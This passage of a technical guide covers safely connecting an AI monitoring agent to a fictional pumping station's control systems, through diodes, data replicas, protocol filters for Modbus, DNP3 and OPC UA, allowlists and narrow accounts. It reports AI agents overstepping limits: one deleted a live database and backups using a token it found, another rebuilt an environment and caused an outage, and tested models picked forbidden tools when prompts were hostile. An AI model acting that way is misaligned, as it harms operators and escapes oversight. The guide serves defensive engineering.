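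The station sends data so slowly that the time between copies matters more than the number of packets. A second copy sent a minute after the first protects against any interruption shorter than a minute. But if the receiving computer is down for ten minutes during an update, it misses the first copies of 240,000 samples, about seven times the daily random loss, and the later copies recover only a tenth of them. The sending program could fill such gaps by resending the whole day's data every night. That is 553 megabytes, which takes just over seven minutes at 10 megabits per second.

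Nobody inside the plant will notice if the receiving side fails. Ginter points out that the protected system can't even detect whether the receiving box is switched on. The alarm for missing data therefore has to be outside the plant. Without that alarm, the replica could show a tank level of 62% for hours after the last packet arrived, and the agent would report no change.

### A copy in the buffer network

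A utility can use the replica without the diode. The sending program opens a connection from the plant to the replica in the buffer network and pushes new readings over it, while a firewall blocks any connection in the other direction. The agent connects to the replica from the office side, so no single connection runs from the agent to the plant.

This follows the general layout that the NCSC recommends for sharing plant data, although the NCSC's version also requires the transfer into the buffer network to be one-way. Office systems query the copy over a secure web interface with strong authentication. The agent never needs an industrial protocol such as Modbus, so those protocols can stay inside the plant.

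Pushing also lets the plant decide which data leaves. An agent that pulls data can request any tag its login can read, but in a push design the sending program sends only the tags on a fixed list. If the list contains only the 20 tags needed to monitor the two pumps, the other 380 are not in the replica for the agent to read.

The weakness compared with a diode is that the replica's server still sends replies into the plant.

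### Why a rule for outgoing connections lets replies in

A firewall that permits only outgoing connections controls which computer may start an exchange, but once the connection is open, information can flow both ways. Similarly, when a telephone can only make outgoing calls, the person at the other end can still talk.

NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* explains the mechanism. When the station's SCADA server opens a connection to the agent's server in the office, the firewall checks its rules. If they allow the connection, the firewall adds a row to its state table with both computers' addresses and port numbers and the state of the connection. The computers then exchange three short messages to set up the connection, one of which comes from the office. After that, the firewall marks the row as "established" and lets through all further traffic that matches it, including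 packets from the office to the station.

The firewall can't drop the replies, because TCP would stop working without acknowledgements. UDP, a simpler protocol, doesn't need them. But many firewalls also record outgoing UDP packets in a table, and they accept incoming ones with matching addresses and ports until a timer runs out.

An engineer can send the readings over UDP and add a firewall rule that drops every incoming packet. The NCSC describes UDP with enforced network rules as the simplest form of one-way flow. This setup works as long as nobody changes the rule and the firewall has no exploitable flaw. Story and den Besten don't count a firewall as a diode, because an attacker who takes it over can rewrite its rules. Some products sold as "unidirectional" may rely on software in this way, so a buyer should ask which physical part needed for return traffic is missing.

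The harm a reply can do depends on the plant program that receives it. A program that only checks for the word "received" is hard to exploit through a reply, unless it has a flaw. But some data collectors also request new settings or waiting tasks from the outside server and carry out whatever comes back. A control command could reach such a collector as a reply, even if the firewall refuses every incoming connection. Engineers should turn off these features or choose a sending program without them.

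This is also why a copy in the buffer network is safer than an outgoing connection straight to the agent's server. With the copy, replies come from a database server that does one job, rather than from a computer that the agent may be able to program. In either case, the outgoing rule should name one source, one destination and one port. NIST suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones, and notes that practice varies considerably.

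A direct connection with read rights has none of these barriers, so only the permissions at the SCADA server or the PLC separate a read from a write. The NCSC says that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over plant equipment, which is hardest to guarantee with a direct connection.

### What a one-way path does not stop

A diode guarantees only the direction of the data, as the NCSC stresses. It will pass a wrong reading from a faulty sensor or an instruction that someone has planted in a tag's description. An intruder on the office network could also alter the replica. In any of these cases the agent may produce a false report, though it still can't send a command through the diode.

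The path also does not secure a plant's other connections. On 29 December 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers were already inside when they tried and failed to log in to the plant's firewall. They had entered through a controller with a cellular modem, which the plant used to communicate with the grid operator over a private mobile network. Any device on that network could contact any other.

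The plant's operators reacted quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Replacing the firewall with a diode would not have kept the attackers out. CERT Polska found that similar configurations were common in Poland and advises plants to treat such private networks as untrusted. Staff at first blamed the shutdown on a mistake by contractors, so a utility may not recognise a breach of this kind even after the equipment stops.

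Remote support by equipment vendors is a more familiar second connection. The NCSC advises routing it through a controlled intermediary in the buffer network and enabling it only when someone needs it. A diode for the agent's data adds little protection if a vendor's remote login is always open.

An outgoing diode also does not keep plant data secret. Military networks often use diodes in the opposite direction, so that information can enter a secret network but cannot leave it. A plant's diode is meant to let data out while protecting the equipment from outside influence. The main protection against leaks is therefore the sending program's short list of tags.

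People can also carry information back. Ginter describes vendors who watch copies of a plant's screens from outside and advise the staff by telephone. This is a sensible way to get support without a return connection, but bad advice can reach the staff the same way.

### Cost, delay and updates

Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, according to Story and den Besten, while the parts for theirs cost about $70. The cheap version is good for trying out the idea, but a utility that relied on it would have to maintain the software itself and use dependable computers on each side. Story and den Besten's Mac minis crashed repeatedly during long tests. They also found that commercial vendors publish no reliability data, so a utility can't assume the more expensive diode is more reliable. With either version, the utility also has to pay for the replica and for someone to maintain it.

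Regulation can offset part of the cost. Ginter reported in 2013 that the proposed fifth version of the US grid security standards would exempt medium-impact sites from 37 of 103 requirements if they had no two-way outside connection. The exemption never applied to waterworks. Ginter worked for a company that sells one-way gateways, and the standards have changed since, so a grid operator should check the current text.

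Delay is rarely a problem for monitoring. Even a nightly transfer would be enough to predict bearing failures. OPSWAT, another vendor, lists a tested delay of 10.6 milliseconds for TCP traffic through its gateway and 0.7 milliseconds for UDP. It also says the gateway averages more than 50,000 hours between failures, or nearly six years. When the gateway fails, the agent stops receiving readings, but the pumps continue as before.

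Updates take more planning with a diode, because they can no longer reach the plant's own computers over the same link. Somebody has to bring them in another way, such as on a scanned USB drive, and that route needs its own checks. Adding a tag to the sending program's list may also take a visit to the station. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) notes that diodes seldom need patching, whereas firewalls regularly need new firmware. The agent is easier to update because it is outside the plant, and a new model requires no change on the protected side.

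A diode is also useful during an attack. The NCSC points out that a site may be able to keep sending telemetry while it cuts every other connection. The utility could still see the tank level from outside, although it should check that the values stay within the expected range.

### Pressure to add a return channel

Once the agent is useful, people will want to send something back. An operator may ask for its warnings on the SCADA screen, or the vendor may want to adjust the sending program remotely. Each request is reasonable, but granting any of them would end the one-way design.

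Adding a second diode that points inwards creates a two-way connection, and software inside the plant then has to process whatever arrives. The NCSC calls this arrangement an anti-pattern, meaning a common design to avoid. Where data must flow in both directions, it points to specialised systems that check the structure of incoming data in hardware before any software reads it. These systems are hard to justify for a pump's health score.

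Another product opens the path temporarily. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* promotes a switch that limits how often and for how long outside networks can reach the plant's software. If the station used one for two hours a month, the path would be open for less than 0.3% of the year. This is far better than a permanent connection and may suit occasional vendor support. But an intruder already on the office network can wait for the switch to open the path, so the utility should disconnect the agent's computers before it does.

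### When a weaker design is reasonable

The NCSC suggests considering hardware controls for high-threat or high-risk environments, and presents its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. Whether to install a diode should depend mainly on the worst outcome a command could cause. A diode is easy to justify at a large chemical works or a station that supplies a whole city. At the fictional station, float switches and staff who can run the pumps by hand limit the damage, so a copy in the buffer network may be enough.

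Postponing the diode also makes sense if the plant has worse security gaps. A utility with a limited budget gains more from removing the forgotten connector and closing permanent vendor logins than from putting a diode on one of several paths. The utility can set up the replica now and add the diode later without changing how the agent works, since it queries the same database either way.

A firewall rule for outgoing connections can be adequate when the computer behind it cannot control the process. For example, the utility could fit separate vibration sensors to the pumps and connect them to a recorder that has no link to the PLC or the SCADA server. An attacker who took over that recorder through a reply could falsify the vibration readings but could not change a pump's speed.

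A direct connection is best kept for test equipment, where a mistaken write damages nothing important. If an old plant has no historian to copy, a small computer can read the PLC and pass the values outwards, so the agent still doesn't need a direct connection.

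## Limiting the requests an agent can send

A copy of the historian does not suit every monitoring job. The fictional station's software samples each tag once a second, so a drive fault that appears and clears within 200 milliseconds may go unrecorded. The PLC's error counters may never reach the historian either. An agent that investigates such faults has to query live equipment, and something outside the agent has to separate read requests from commands.

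### Read and write messages in three protocols

Every Modbus request starts with a one-byte function code that identifies the operation. In Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), codes 1 to 4 read values, codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 write them, and code 23 does both. These codes are the same in V1.1b3, the edition that the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* page now lists. A request to read one register and a request to write the value 1 to it are both five bytes long and differ only in the first byte, which is 3 for the read and 6 for the write.

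Code 23 both writes and reads, and it is easy to misjudge because it returns data like a read. According to MathWorks' *Write and Read Multiple Holding Registers*, the device always performs the write first. Codes 21 and 22 also write. Code 8, a diagnostic request for devices on serial lines, can restart a device's communications or stop it from answering. The specification leaves codes 65 to 72 and 100 to 110 for users to define, so their meaning depends on the device.

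Modbus also sorts values into four tables, two of them read-only. The read-only tables don't reliably protect values from being changed, because a device may map all four tables onto the same memory, which Modbus-IDA calls very common. A value that the agent reads from a read-only table might then be one that someone can change through another address.

Many electricity and water utilities use the DNP3 protocol to reach remote sites. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* lists code 1 as read and code 2 as write, which stores data in the device. Commands to outputs use codes 3 to 6. Code 3 selects an output and code 4 then operates it, while codes 5 and 6 operate it in a single message. A filter that refused only code 2 would still let through a command to start a pump. An agent that only reads needs code 1, plus code 0 to confirm that data arrived.

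Some other DNP3 codes can also change a device's data or operation, although they sound like routine maintenance. Codes 9 and 10 copy values and then reset the originals to zero, which could wipe the running-hours counter that the station's agent uses to predict wear. Codes 13 and 14 restart the device, code 27 deletes a file, and code 31 activates a new configuration. The network monitor Zeek also recognises codes 16 to 18, one of which stops an application on the device.

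OPC UA has no comparable list of codes to sort. Instead, the server holds a set of permissions for each item. The OPC Foundation's *8.55 PermissionType* defines 17 of them, including separate ones for reading a value, writing it and calling a method. A monitoring agent needs at most four: Browse, Read, ReadHistory and ReceiveEvents. The server stores the permissions as one number, in which each permission is a power of two:

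2⁰ + 2⁵ + 2⁷ + 2¹¹ = 2,209

If an engineer finds 6,305 instead, someone has added 2¹², the permission to call methods.

Methods need their own rule because an agent can run a machine by calling them, without writing any values. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that operate factory machines this way, with each method representing a skill the machine offers. In the OPC Foundation's *4 AddressSpace concepts*, the standard's suggested rights for a "Supervisor" include reading live data and calling methods but not writing live data, so anyone who checked only for write permission would mistake the role for read-only.

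New items are another weak point. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.2.9 RolePermissions*, an item with no permissions of its own takes the defaults for its group. If those defaults allow writing, a setpoint that a contractor adds later without setting its permissions will be writable from the start.

| Protocol | Reads | Writes and commands | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Codes 1–4 | Codes 5, 6, 15, 16 | 23 writes before it reads; 21 and 22 write; 8 can silence a device |
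| DNP3 | Code 1 | Codes 2–6 | 9 and 10 reset values; 13 and 14 restart; 27 deletes files; 31 changes the configuration |
| OPC UA | Browse, Read, ReadHistory, ReceiveEvents | Write, Call | Permissions to alter history, or to change the permissions themselves |

### How a filter checks each message

A protocol-aware filter is a program or network device that understands these messages. It sits between the agent's computer and the plant, and handles a Modbus request as follows:

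1. It collects the complete request. One network packet can hold several requests or only part of one, so checking the start of each packet is not enough.
2. It reads the function code, the address, the number of values and any new value. If the length doesn't match the contents, it refuses the request.
3. It compares these details with its rules.
4. It passes a permitted request to the PLC, and answers any other with an error.
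5. It records the request and the decision.

The error message is useful because the agent's software might mistake a silently discarded write for a network fault and try again. Xavier and colleagues built connectors that refuse writes and return a machine-readable reason, so an agent can report that writing is disabled and move on.

Filters vary in how much of a message they can check. According to a manual from the firewall maker Check Point, an engineer can restrict the address range and data type of DNP3 operate commands, but not the value. Such a rule could confine an agent to pump 2 without limiting the speed it requests, so the PLC's program would have to enforce the speed limit. A buyer should therefore check which fields a filter can restrict for each protocol, since a product can "support DNP3" without being able to restrict every field.

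The plant's own server should also refuse disallowed requests where it can. An OPC UA server checks permissions itself and returns an access-denied error, even if the request bypassed the filter. A basic Modbus PLC has no login, so it can't refuse the agent's writes while accepting the operator's. One solution, used in *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026), is to put an OPC UA server in front of such devices. The agent then reads from that server, which can apply the permissions the devices lack. The network must also stop the agent from reaching the devices directly.

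### Hiding a tool and refusing a write

Many products limit an agent by leaving write tools off the list it sees. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing three small language models with a collection of 507 office and software tools. The 200 test tasks were designed to get each model to pick a tool outside its job, for example by presenting a request as coming from the chief financial officer.

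| What the model received | Tasks in which it picked a forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| All tools, with no guidance | 48.5% to 68.5% |
| All tools, with a written list of the permitted ones | 4% to 37% |
| Only the permitted tools | 0% |

These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary operation at a pumping station, because the tasks were deliberately hostile, none of the tools was industrial, and the models had to pick some tool every time. The zero also results from the design, since a model that must choose from a list cannot choose a tool that isn't on it. The middle row is more informative. With an explicit list in the prompt, every model still sometimes chose a tool it wasn't allowed to use, and the rate varied too much to predict.

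If the station's connector hides its write function but still accepts calls to it, a model can change a setpoint by guessing the function's name or taking it from text that an attacker planted. Uppala's proxy therefore checks permission when it lists tools and again when a call arrives. The checks for listing tools took about 1.5 milliseconds in a local test, which is negligible for an agent that needs seconds to choose an action.

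Hiding forbidden tools is still useful as a supplement. In a further test, the models received 100 requests that their permitted tools could not fulfil, and they could decline to use any tool. One model made no call in 86% of cases when the forbidden tools were hidden, compared with 35% when they were visible but prohibited by a prompt. Fewer futile attempts also shorten the log of refusals, which makes a real problem easier to notice.

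### Read-only connectors

The safest connector for a monitoring agent has no code for writing values or calling methods, but few products ship that way. The OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp 2.0.0-preview.4*, a preview connector between AI systems and OPC UA servers, offers several sets of tools. It defaults to the full set, which can write values and alter stored history, so an engineer has to select a smaller set and check what it contains.

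Xavier and colleagues say the switch that disables writes on their connectors is a configuration setting, not authentication. Every call runs with the same rights, whoever made it, and no audit log records the calls. They recommend adding per-tool permissions, logging, and human approval for critical writes before anyone uses the connectors in production. Their tests left out OPC UA methods because the simulated plant could not yet handle them reliably.

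Such connectors will probably become more common and more capable. The OPC Foundation (2026) plans to convert more than 430 industry-specific specifications into formats suited to AI agents. That should help a monitoring agent interpret a pump's data correctly, but it will also make the method that stops the pump easier to find. An obscure data model will then offer even less protection than it does now.

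### Allowlists and lists of forbidden requests

An engineer can write the filter's rules as an allowlist, which refuses any request not on it, or as a list of forbidden requests, which permits everything else. In Modbus, valid request codes run from 1 to 127. A list that forbids only the four familiar write codes permits the other 123, including 21, 22 and 23, which can also write, and any codes the manufacturer has added. An allowlist of codes 1 to 4 refuses the remaining 123 without the engineer having to know what any of them does.

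For a monitoring agent, a gap in an allowlist is also clearly preferable to a gap in a list of forbidden requests. If an allowlist lacks an entry that the agent needs, a report comes back incomplete and somebody complains. A missing entry in a list of forbidden requests may go unnoticed until the agent sends a request that stops a pump. Gaps in an allowlist do create work, however, and an administrator tired of repeated complaints may add an entry that permits everything.

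A short list of prohibitions can guard against that. *Agentao* (2026) describes agent software that answers each tool call with "allow", "prompt" (ask a person) or "deny". The software applies certain safety prohibitions before its ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot override them. The station could put a rule against restarts and configuration changes ahead of its allowlist. The agencies led by ASD's ACSC recommend both lists of approved tools and hard prohibitions.

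### The parts of an allowlist entry

An allowlist entry that names only a tool permits too much. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an allowlisted payment tool, which the model can use to send money to any recipient. Similarly, in an industrial system, an entry that permits "write register" lets the agent change any setpoint in the PLC.

A full entry has eight parts. The second column below fits the station's current agent. The third is for a later stage, when the utility lets the agent adjust a pump to save electricity, which means the agent no longer has read-only access.

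| Part | Reading vibration | Requesting a pump speed |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The agent's own account | The agent's own account |
| Device | The station's PLC | The station's PLC |
| Tag | Vibration of pump 2 | Requested speed of pump 2 |
| Operation | Read | Write |
| Value range | None needed | 30 to 45 hertz |
| Rate | One request every 10 seconds | A change of at most 2 hertz every ten minutes |
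| Plant condition | Any | Tank between 30% and 80% full |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval | 30 days after approval |

Hertz here measures the frequency that the drive supplies to the motor, which sets the motor's speed. "Requested speed" has to be a tag that the PLC's program reads but does not overwrite.

*ToolFence* automates much of this work by having a separate language model draft the permissions for each task. The model receives the user's request and the trusted tool descriptions but never the untrusted material, and a conventional program overwrites certain fields so that the model cannot widen its own authority. This suits an office assistant that gets a new task every hour. A monitoring agent makes much the same requests every day, so an engineer can write its permissions by hand and a colleague can review them in an afternoon.

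### Judging three requests for a pump speed

In the cases below, the rate limit allows one change to the requested speed in any ten minutes, by no more than 2 hertz. The last change in each case was 25 minutes ago.

| Current speed | Tank level | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 hertz | 62% | 40 hertz | Permit, because every part of the entry matches |
| 44 hertz | 62% | 46 hertz | Refuse, because 46 is above the 45-hertz limit |
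| 38 hertz | 84% | 40 hertz | Refuse, because the tank is more than 80% full |

The third request contains the same message as the first. Only the state of the plant makes it unsafe, so a filter that checked only the message would permit both. The filter has to get the tank level directly from the PLC, since an agent could report the wrong level, and it should refuse the change if it has no recent reading.

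The entry would also block a request to slow the pump from 38 to 36 hertz when the tank is at 84%, even though slowing it would help. This is usually acceptable, because the PLC's program and the operator should control the pump outside the normal range. If the utility disagrees, the engineer can add a second entry that applies when the tank is above 80% and permits only speed reductions.

A filter checks the condition only when a request arrives. The agent might be allowed to raise the speed to 45 hertz with the tank at 79%, then send nothing more while the tank keeps filling. The PLC's program therefore needs a matching rule that discards the requested speed and returns to its own calculation once the level leaves the permitted range.

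### Small permitted steps add up

Now start with pump 2 at 45 hertz, and have the agent lower the speed as fast as the entry allows:

45 → 43 → 41 → 39 → 37 → 35 → 33 → 31 → 30

Eight changes, seven of 2 hertz and one of 1, take the pump across the entire range, from 45 hertz to 30. The last comes 70 minutes after the first. Each change is within the range and the rate limit, and the tank can stay between 30% and 80% throughout. The pressure a pump can produce falls roughly with the square of its speed, so at 30 hertz it is about (30/45)² = 44% of its value at 45. At a station that lifts water uphill, the pump might turn without delivering any water.

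A cumulative limit prevents an agent from making a large change through a series of small ones. Suppose an engineer last approved a pump speed of 45 hertz, and the speed must stay within 4 hertz of that value. The agent can lower it to 43 and then to 41, but the filter blocks a request for 39. Only a person should be able to reset the approved value, because an agent that could reset it could also shift the allowed range.

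That rule still allows constant small changes. An agent could alternate between 45 and 43 hertz every ten minutes, making 144 changes a day totaling 288 hertz, while keeping the speed within 2 hertz of the approved value. A second limit on total movement, such as 12 hertz a day, would stop it after six changes and reduce wear on the equipment.

Recent research on agents has begun to include such running totals. *ToolFence* gives each permitted call a budget, and *TraceGrant* (2026) tracks how much of a task's budget is left at each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes checks that examine the relationships between calls. At a plant, the budget should be set per pump rather than per agent or task. Otherwise, each new agent or task would get a fresh allowance. The filter also has to store the total somewhere that survives a restart.

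Separate limits on each pump may not prevent a problem caused by both. Slowing pumps 1 and 2 by 4 hertz each might leave too little flow in a heatwave, even though slowing only one would not. The engineer can add a condition on the station's total flow, or let the agent adjust only one pump at a time.

### Outdated entries

An allowlist can become unsafe if the plant's equipment changes after the list is written. PLC registers hold whole numbers, so the station might store 40 hertz as 400, in tenths of a hertz, and the filter would permit values from 300 to 450. If a contractor later installs a drive that uses hundredths, those same values mean 3 to 4.5 hertz. The filter would keep approving requests that nearly stop the pump, and its log would show nothing unusual.

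Changes to the PLC's program can cause a similar problem. If a value moves to a different address, a permitted write can change the wrong setpoint. ASD's ACSC warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents more access than intended. The plant's procedure for approving changes should therefore cover the filter's entries. Expiry dates help with forgotten entries, but only if renewing an entry requires checking it against the equipment. A second limit inside the PLC, in the drive's units, would catch the scaling mistake immediately.

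### Traffic the filter cannot read

Encryption that protects messages from outsiders can also hide them from the filter. A secure version of Modbus sends each message over TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, and uses its own network port. Few plants have it so far. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* notes that it appeared only in 2018 and that industrial equipment stays in service for a long time. OPC UA connections, however, are often encrypted.

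To let the filter read encrypted requests, the engineer can end the agent's connection at the filter and have it open a second connection to the plant. The filter then holds the keys to both connections, so it needs at least as much protection as the SCADA server. With OPC UA, it's often simpler to leave the connection intact and rely on the server's permissions. DNP3 may gain more built-in checks. The DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* lists a new authentication method and an authorisation protocol among the group's recent and current work.

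Proprietary protocols are harder to filter, because the filter's maker may not know what each message does. Firewall administrators sometimes let unrecognised traffic through to avoid interrupting production. On an agent's connection, the filter should refuse such traffic by default, since interrupting a report does very little harm. If the agent needs data that only a proprietary protocol provides, a small program with a fixed set of read requests can fetch it.

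### Reads that overload old devices

A filter that permits every read can still let an agent disrupt a plant. Suppose the station's PLC answers one request per 10-millisecond cycle, or 100 a second. An agent that requests all 400 tags separately takes up the PLC's communications for four seconds, which delays updates to the operator's screen. A Modbus response can hold 125 registers, so if each tag fits in one register and the registers are adjacent, the agent could collect the same data with four requests in 40 milliseconds.

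How much work a request creates isn't always obvious from its name. In tests by Xavier and colleagues on a simulated OPC UA plant, reading one temperature took about 3 milliseconds, while listing all the variables took 104. Their connector also checks the server's status before each operation, which adds a request the agent didn't make. An old controller on a slow radio link could take far longer to respond than a simulation on the same computer.

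Read entries therefore need a rate limit as much as write entries do. It is better still for the filter to read the PLC once a second and answer the agent from the stored values, so that the load on the PLC stays the same however often the agent repeats a request. Reading once a second can miss a fault that lasts only 200 milliseconds, so the PLC has to record such faults itself for the agent to read later.

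### Tools that go around the filter

The most serious failure occurs when the agent's requests bypass a working filter, as they could through the station's charting tool. In PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a command line and ready-made software libraries for several industrial protocols, so the agents could send messages to a PLC without a connector. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

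Credentials can also give an agent a way around limits on its tools. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a system that lets people control machines in ordinary language, using tools to read, write and adjust OPC UA values. The model's instructions include the servers' addresses and, where needed, the credentials for them. If a monitoring agent were set up the same way, removing the write and adjust tools would still leave the model with the addresses and credentials it needed to log in by another method.

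The agent should be able to reach the plant only through the filter. The plant's firewall should accept connections from the filter and refuse any from the agent's computer, and the filter should hold the plant credentials so that they never appear in a prompt or a file the agent can open. Any scripts the agent needs to draw charts can run on a computer with no network connection to the plant, using data the filter has already returned. A third-party connector should be confined in the same way, because it may contain functions that its documentation does not mention.

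## Giving the agent its own account and keeping its rights narrow

Every allowlist entry for the fictional station's agent starts with the agent's own account. If an engineer uses the same login to change setpoints, the server has to accept setpoint changes from that login and cannot distinguish the engineer's changes from the agent's. The account must belong to the agent alone and have only the rights its job needs. Security engineers call limiting rights in this way least privilege.

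A program proves which account it is using by presenting a credential, such as a password, a certificate or a token (a string of characters used instead of a password). Anyone who obtains the credential gets the account's rights.

### How an agent comes to hold too many rights

The quickest way to get an agent working is to start it on a computer where an engineer is already logged in. It then needs no account of its own and can do whatever the engineer can. A similar arrangement seems to have contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's programming agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate a faulty environment, causing a 13-hour outage in part of mainland China. Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

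Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool, or a manual action, could have caused the same problem. Its spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe rights that were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

Agents can also get too many rights from a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. To save effort, an integrator may give the agent the account that the station's backup program already uses. If the backup program can restore settings, the agent can change them. Both programs appear in the log under the same name. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that harmful actions under a trusted identity can look legitimate and delay detection.

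An account may also keep rights it was given during a trial. An integrator in a hurry may grant write access to rule out a permission problem, then forget to withdraw it because a surplus right causes no error. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess rights in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. These figures don't come from plants, but plant accounts can collect unused rights in the same way. Withdrawing a right may not take effect immediately, because some software checks permissions only when it starts.

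An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent ran into a credential problem and searched the company's code without asking. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups.

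heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the last available backup was three months old. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete stored data. Before the station's agent goes into service, an engineer should search every file it can open for saved credentials and test what each one permits.

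An unnecessary access right is riskier in the hands of an agent than in those of a careful engineer, who would probably not use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, across 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents may also switch to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure. Its tests used simulated tools, so the rates in a plant could differ. But an old PLC may time out several times a day, and each timeout could prompt the agent to try another tool.

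### AI tools that staff install themselves

Staff can create the same problem without any official project. An engineer who installs an AI assistant to tidy up reports may be putting it on the laptop that holds the PLC's programming software. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article in Manufacturing Business Technology, points out that the assistant works within the engineer's logged-in session and has the same access as the engineer. In one of its invented examples, an engineer asks for help with a slow laptop, and the assistant deletes large unused files, including production records on a shared drive that the engineer reached through a remote session.

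Because the assistant has no account of its own, a review of the plant's accounts would not find it, and the log would show its deletions under the engineer's name.

In March 2026, China's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center warned about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a computer on instructions in ordinary language. *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), the notice published in full by Huanqiu, says that OpenClaw needs extensive system rights when companies install it on operator and engineering workstations. It warns that the agent could then ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong commands, or accidentally post process data on the internet. The center advises against giving OpenClaw system-level rights and forbids connecting it directly to control networks. The notice counts more than 80 known vulnerabilities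 in the software but describes no accident at a plant.

Plant work is safest on a separate laptop that runs only approved programs. Engineers can then use AI features in office software on another machine. A utility that can't afford two laptops can require a separate plant login that has no saved password and closes after each job. This is weaker, because an assistant that runs during the job still gets access. Either rule will be easier to follow if staff also have an approved assistant that reads the historian's copy.

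### What the May 2026 guidance recommends

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA announced on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Predicting bearing wear is fairly low-risk, since a wrong answer usually leads to a wasted inspection or a late repair. How sensitive the readings are depends on the site.

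The guidance is mainly about office IT and its examples are invented, so a plant has to adapt it. The table lists the guidance's recommendations, each with one way to apply it at the station.

| Step | What the agencies recommend | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | Give each agent its own keys or certificate, list it in a registry, and refuse any agent or key not listed | The agent has a certificate that no person or other program uses |
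| Short-lived credentials | Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete | The credential for each hourly check lasts ten minutes |
| Check on every request | Verify identity and permission at a central point for each request | The filter checks every read and refuses it if the check fails |
| No power over its own rights | Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or delegating without approval unless the grant is recorded and expires | Only an engineer's administrator account can edit the agent's rights |
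| Separate roles | Define roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries | The agent is a reader, and no agent is an actuator |
| Owner and expiry | Assign responsibility for errors, and limit rights to the timeframe needed | The maintenance manager renews each right yearly or lets it lapse |
| Regular comparison | Compare the registry with the agents actually running, and audit privileges for drift | An engineer also compares rights held with rights used every three months |

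Checking every request adds little delay. In the Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe, a check takes 3.2 milliseconds on average, so an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would wait about three seconds in total.

The rule against agents changing their own rights has to cover indirect changes too. If the station's agent saves its reports on the server that stores the filter's settings, it may be able to overwrite those settings. The expiry dates would also be pointless if an agent could renew its own rights.

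### What short-lived credentials prevent

Short-lived credentials mainly protect against forgotten copies. A password left in a backup after a trial may still work months later, whereas a credential that expires after ten minutes will be useless to anyone who finds it there.

Short-lived credentials offer less protection against an intruder who is already on the agent's computer. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. A one-hour credential would often still be valid by then, and the intruder might request another, as the agent does. In that case, narrow rights limit the harm because the intruder can read only 20 tags and cannot change anything.

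*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing an agent's permissions separately for each task. It argues that an agent can't misuse a credential the system never issued, however capable the agent becomes. But an agent can still find a different credential, as the one at PocketOS did. A monitoring agent's tasks rarely change, so the station can use a simpler version, with one credential for the hourly bearing check and another for a monthly energy report. Neither credential needs access to the other's tags.

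### Readers and actuators

Separating the reader, which gathers information, from the actuator, which makes changes, keeps untrusted text such as maintenance notes away from the account that can operate a pump. If an instruction planted in that text manipulates the reader, its account still lacks the permissions to carry it out.

The separation has no practical effect if both credentials are in the same folder, or if the actuator acts on any message the reader sends. An actuator should accept only a few fixed requests, with no free text, and check each against its own measurements. Sub-agents that an agent creates need similar limits, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that none receive broader authority than its part of the task requires.

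### Comparing rights held with rights used

Suppose the connector left over from the station's trial logs in with an account that can read all 400 tags and write 40 setpoints and modes. Over three months, the server's log shows that the agent read 20 tags and wrote none. It used 20 of its 440 rights:

20 ÷ 440 ≈ 4.5%

The percentage is a poor guide to what to remove first. Withdrawing the 380 unused read rights would raise it to 33% but leave the agent able to change every setpoint. The engineer should withdraw the 40 write rights immediately, since a monitoring agent never needs them.

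Deciding whether to keep an unused read right takes more judgement. The agent may need a flow reading only in a heatwave, and three months of winter logs would not show that. The right's owner can make the decision and should record the reason.

### The July 2026 proposal for critical infrastructure

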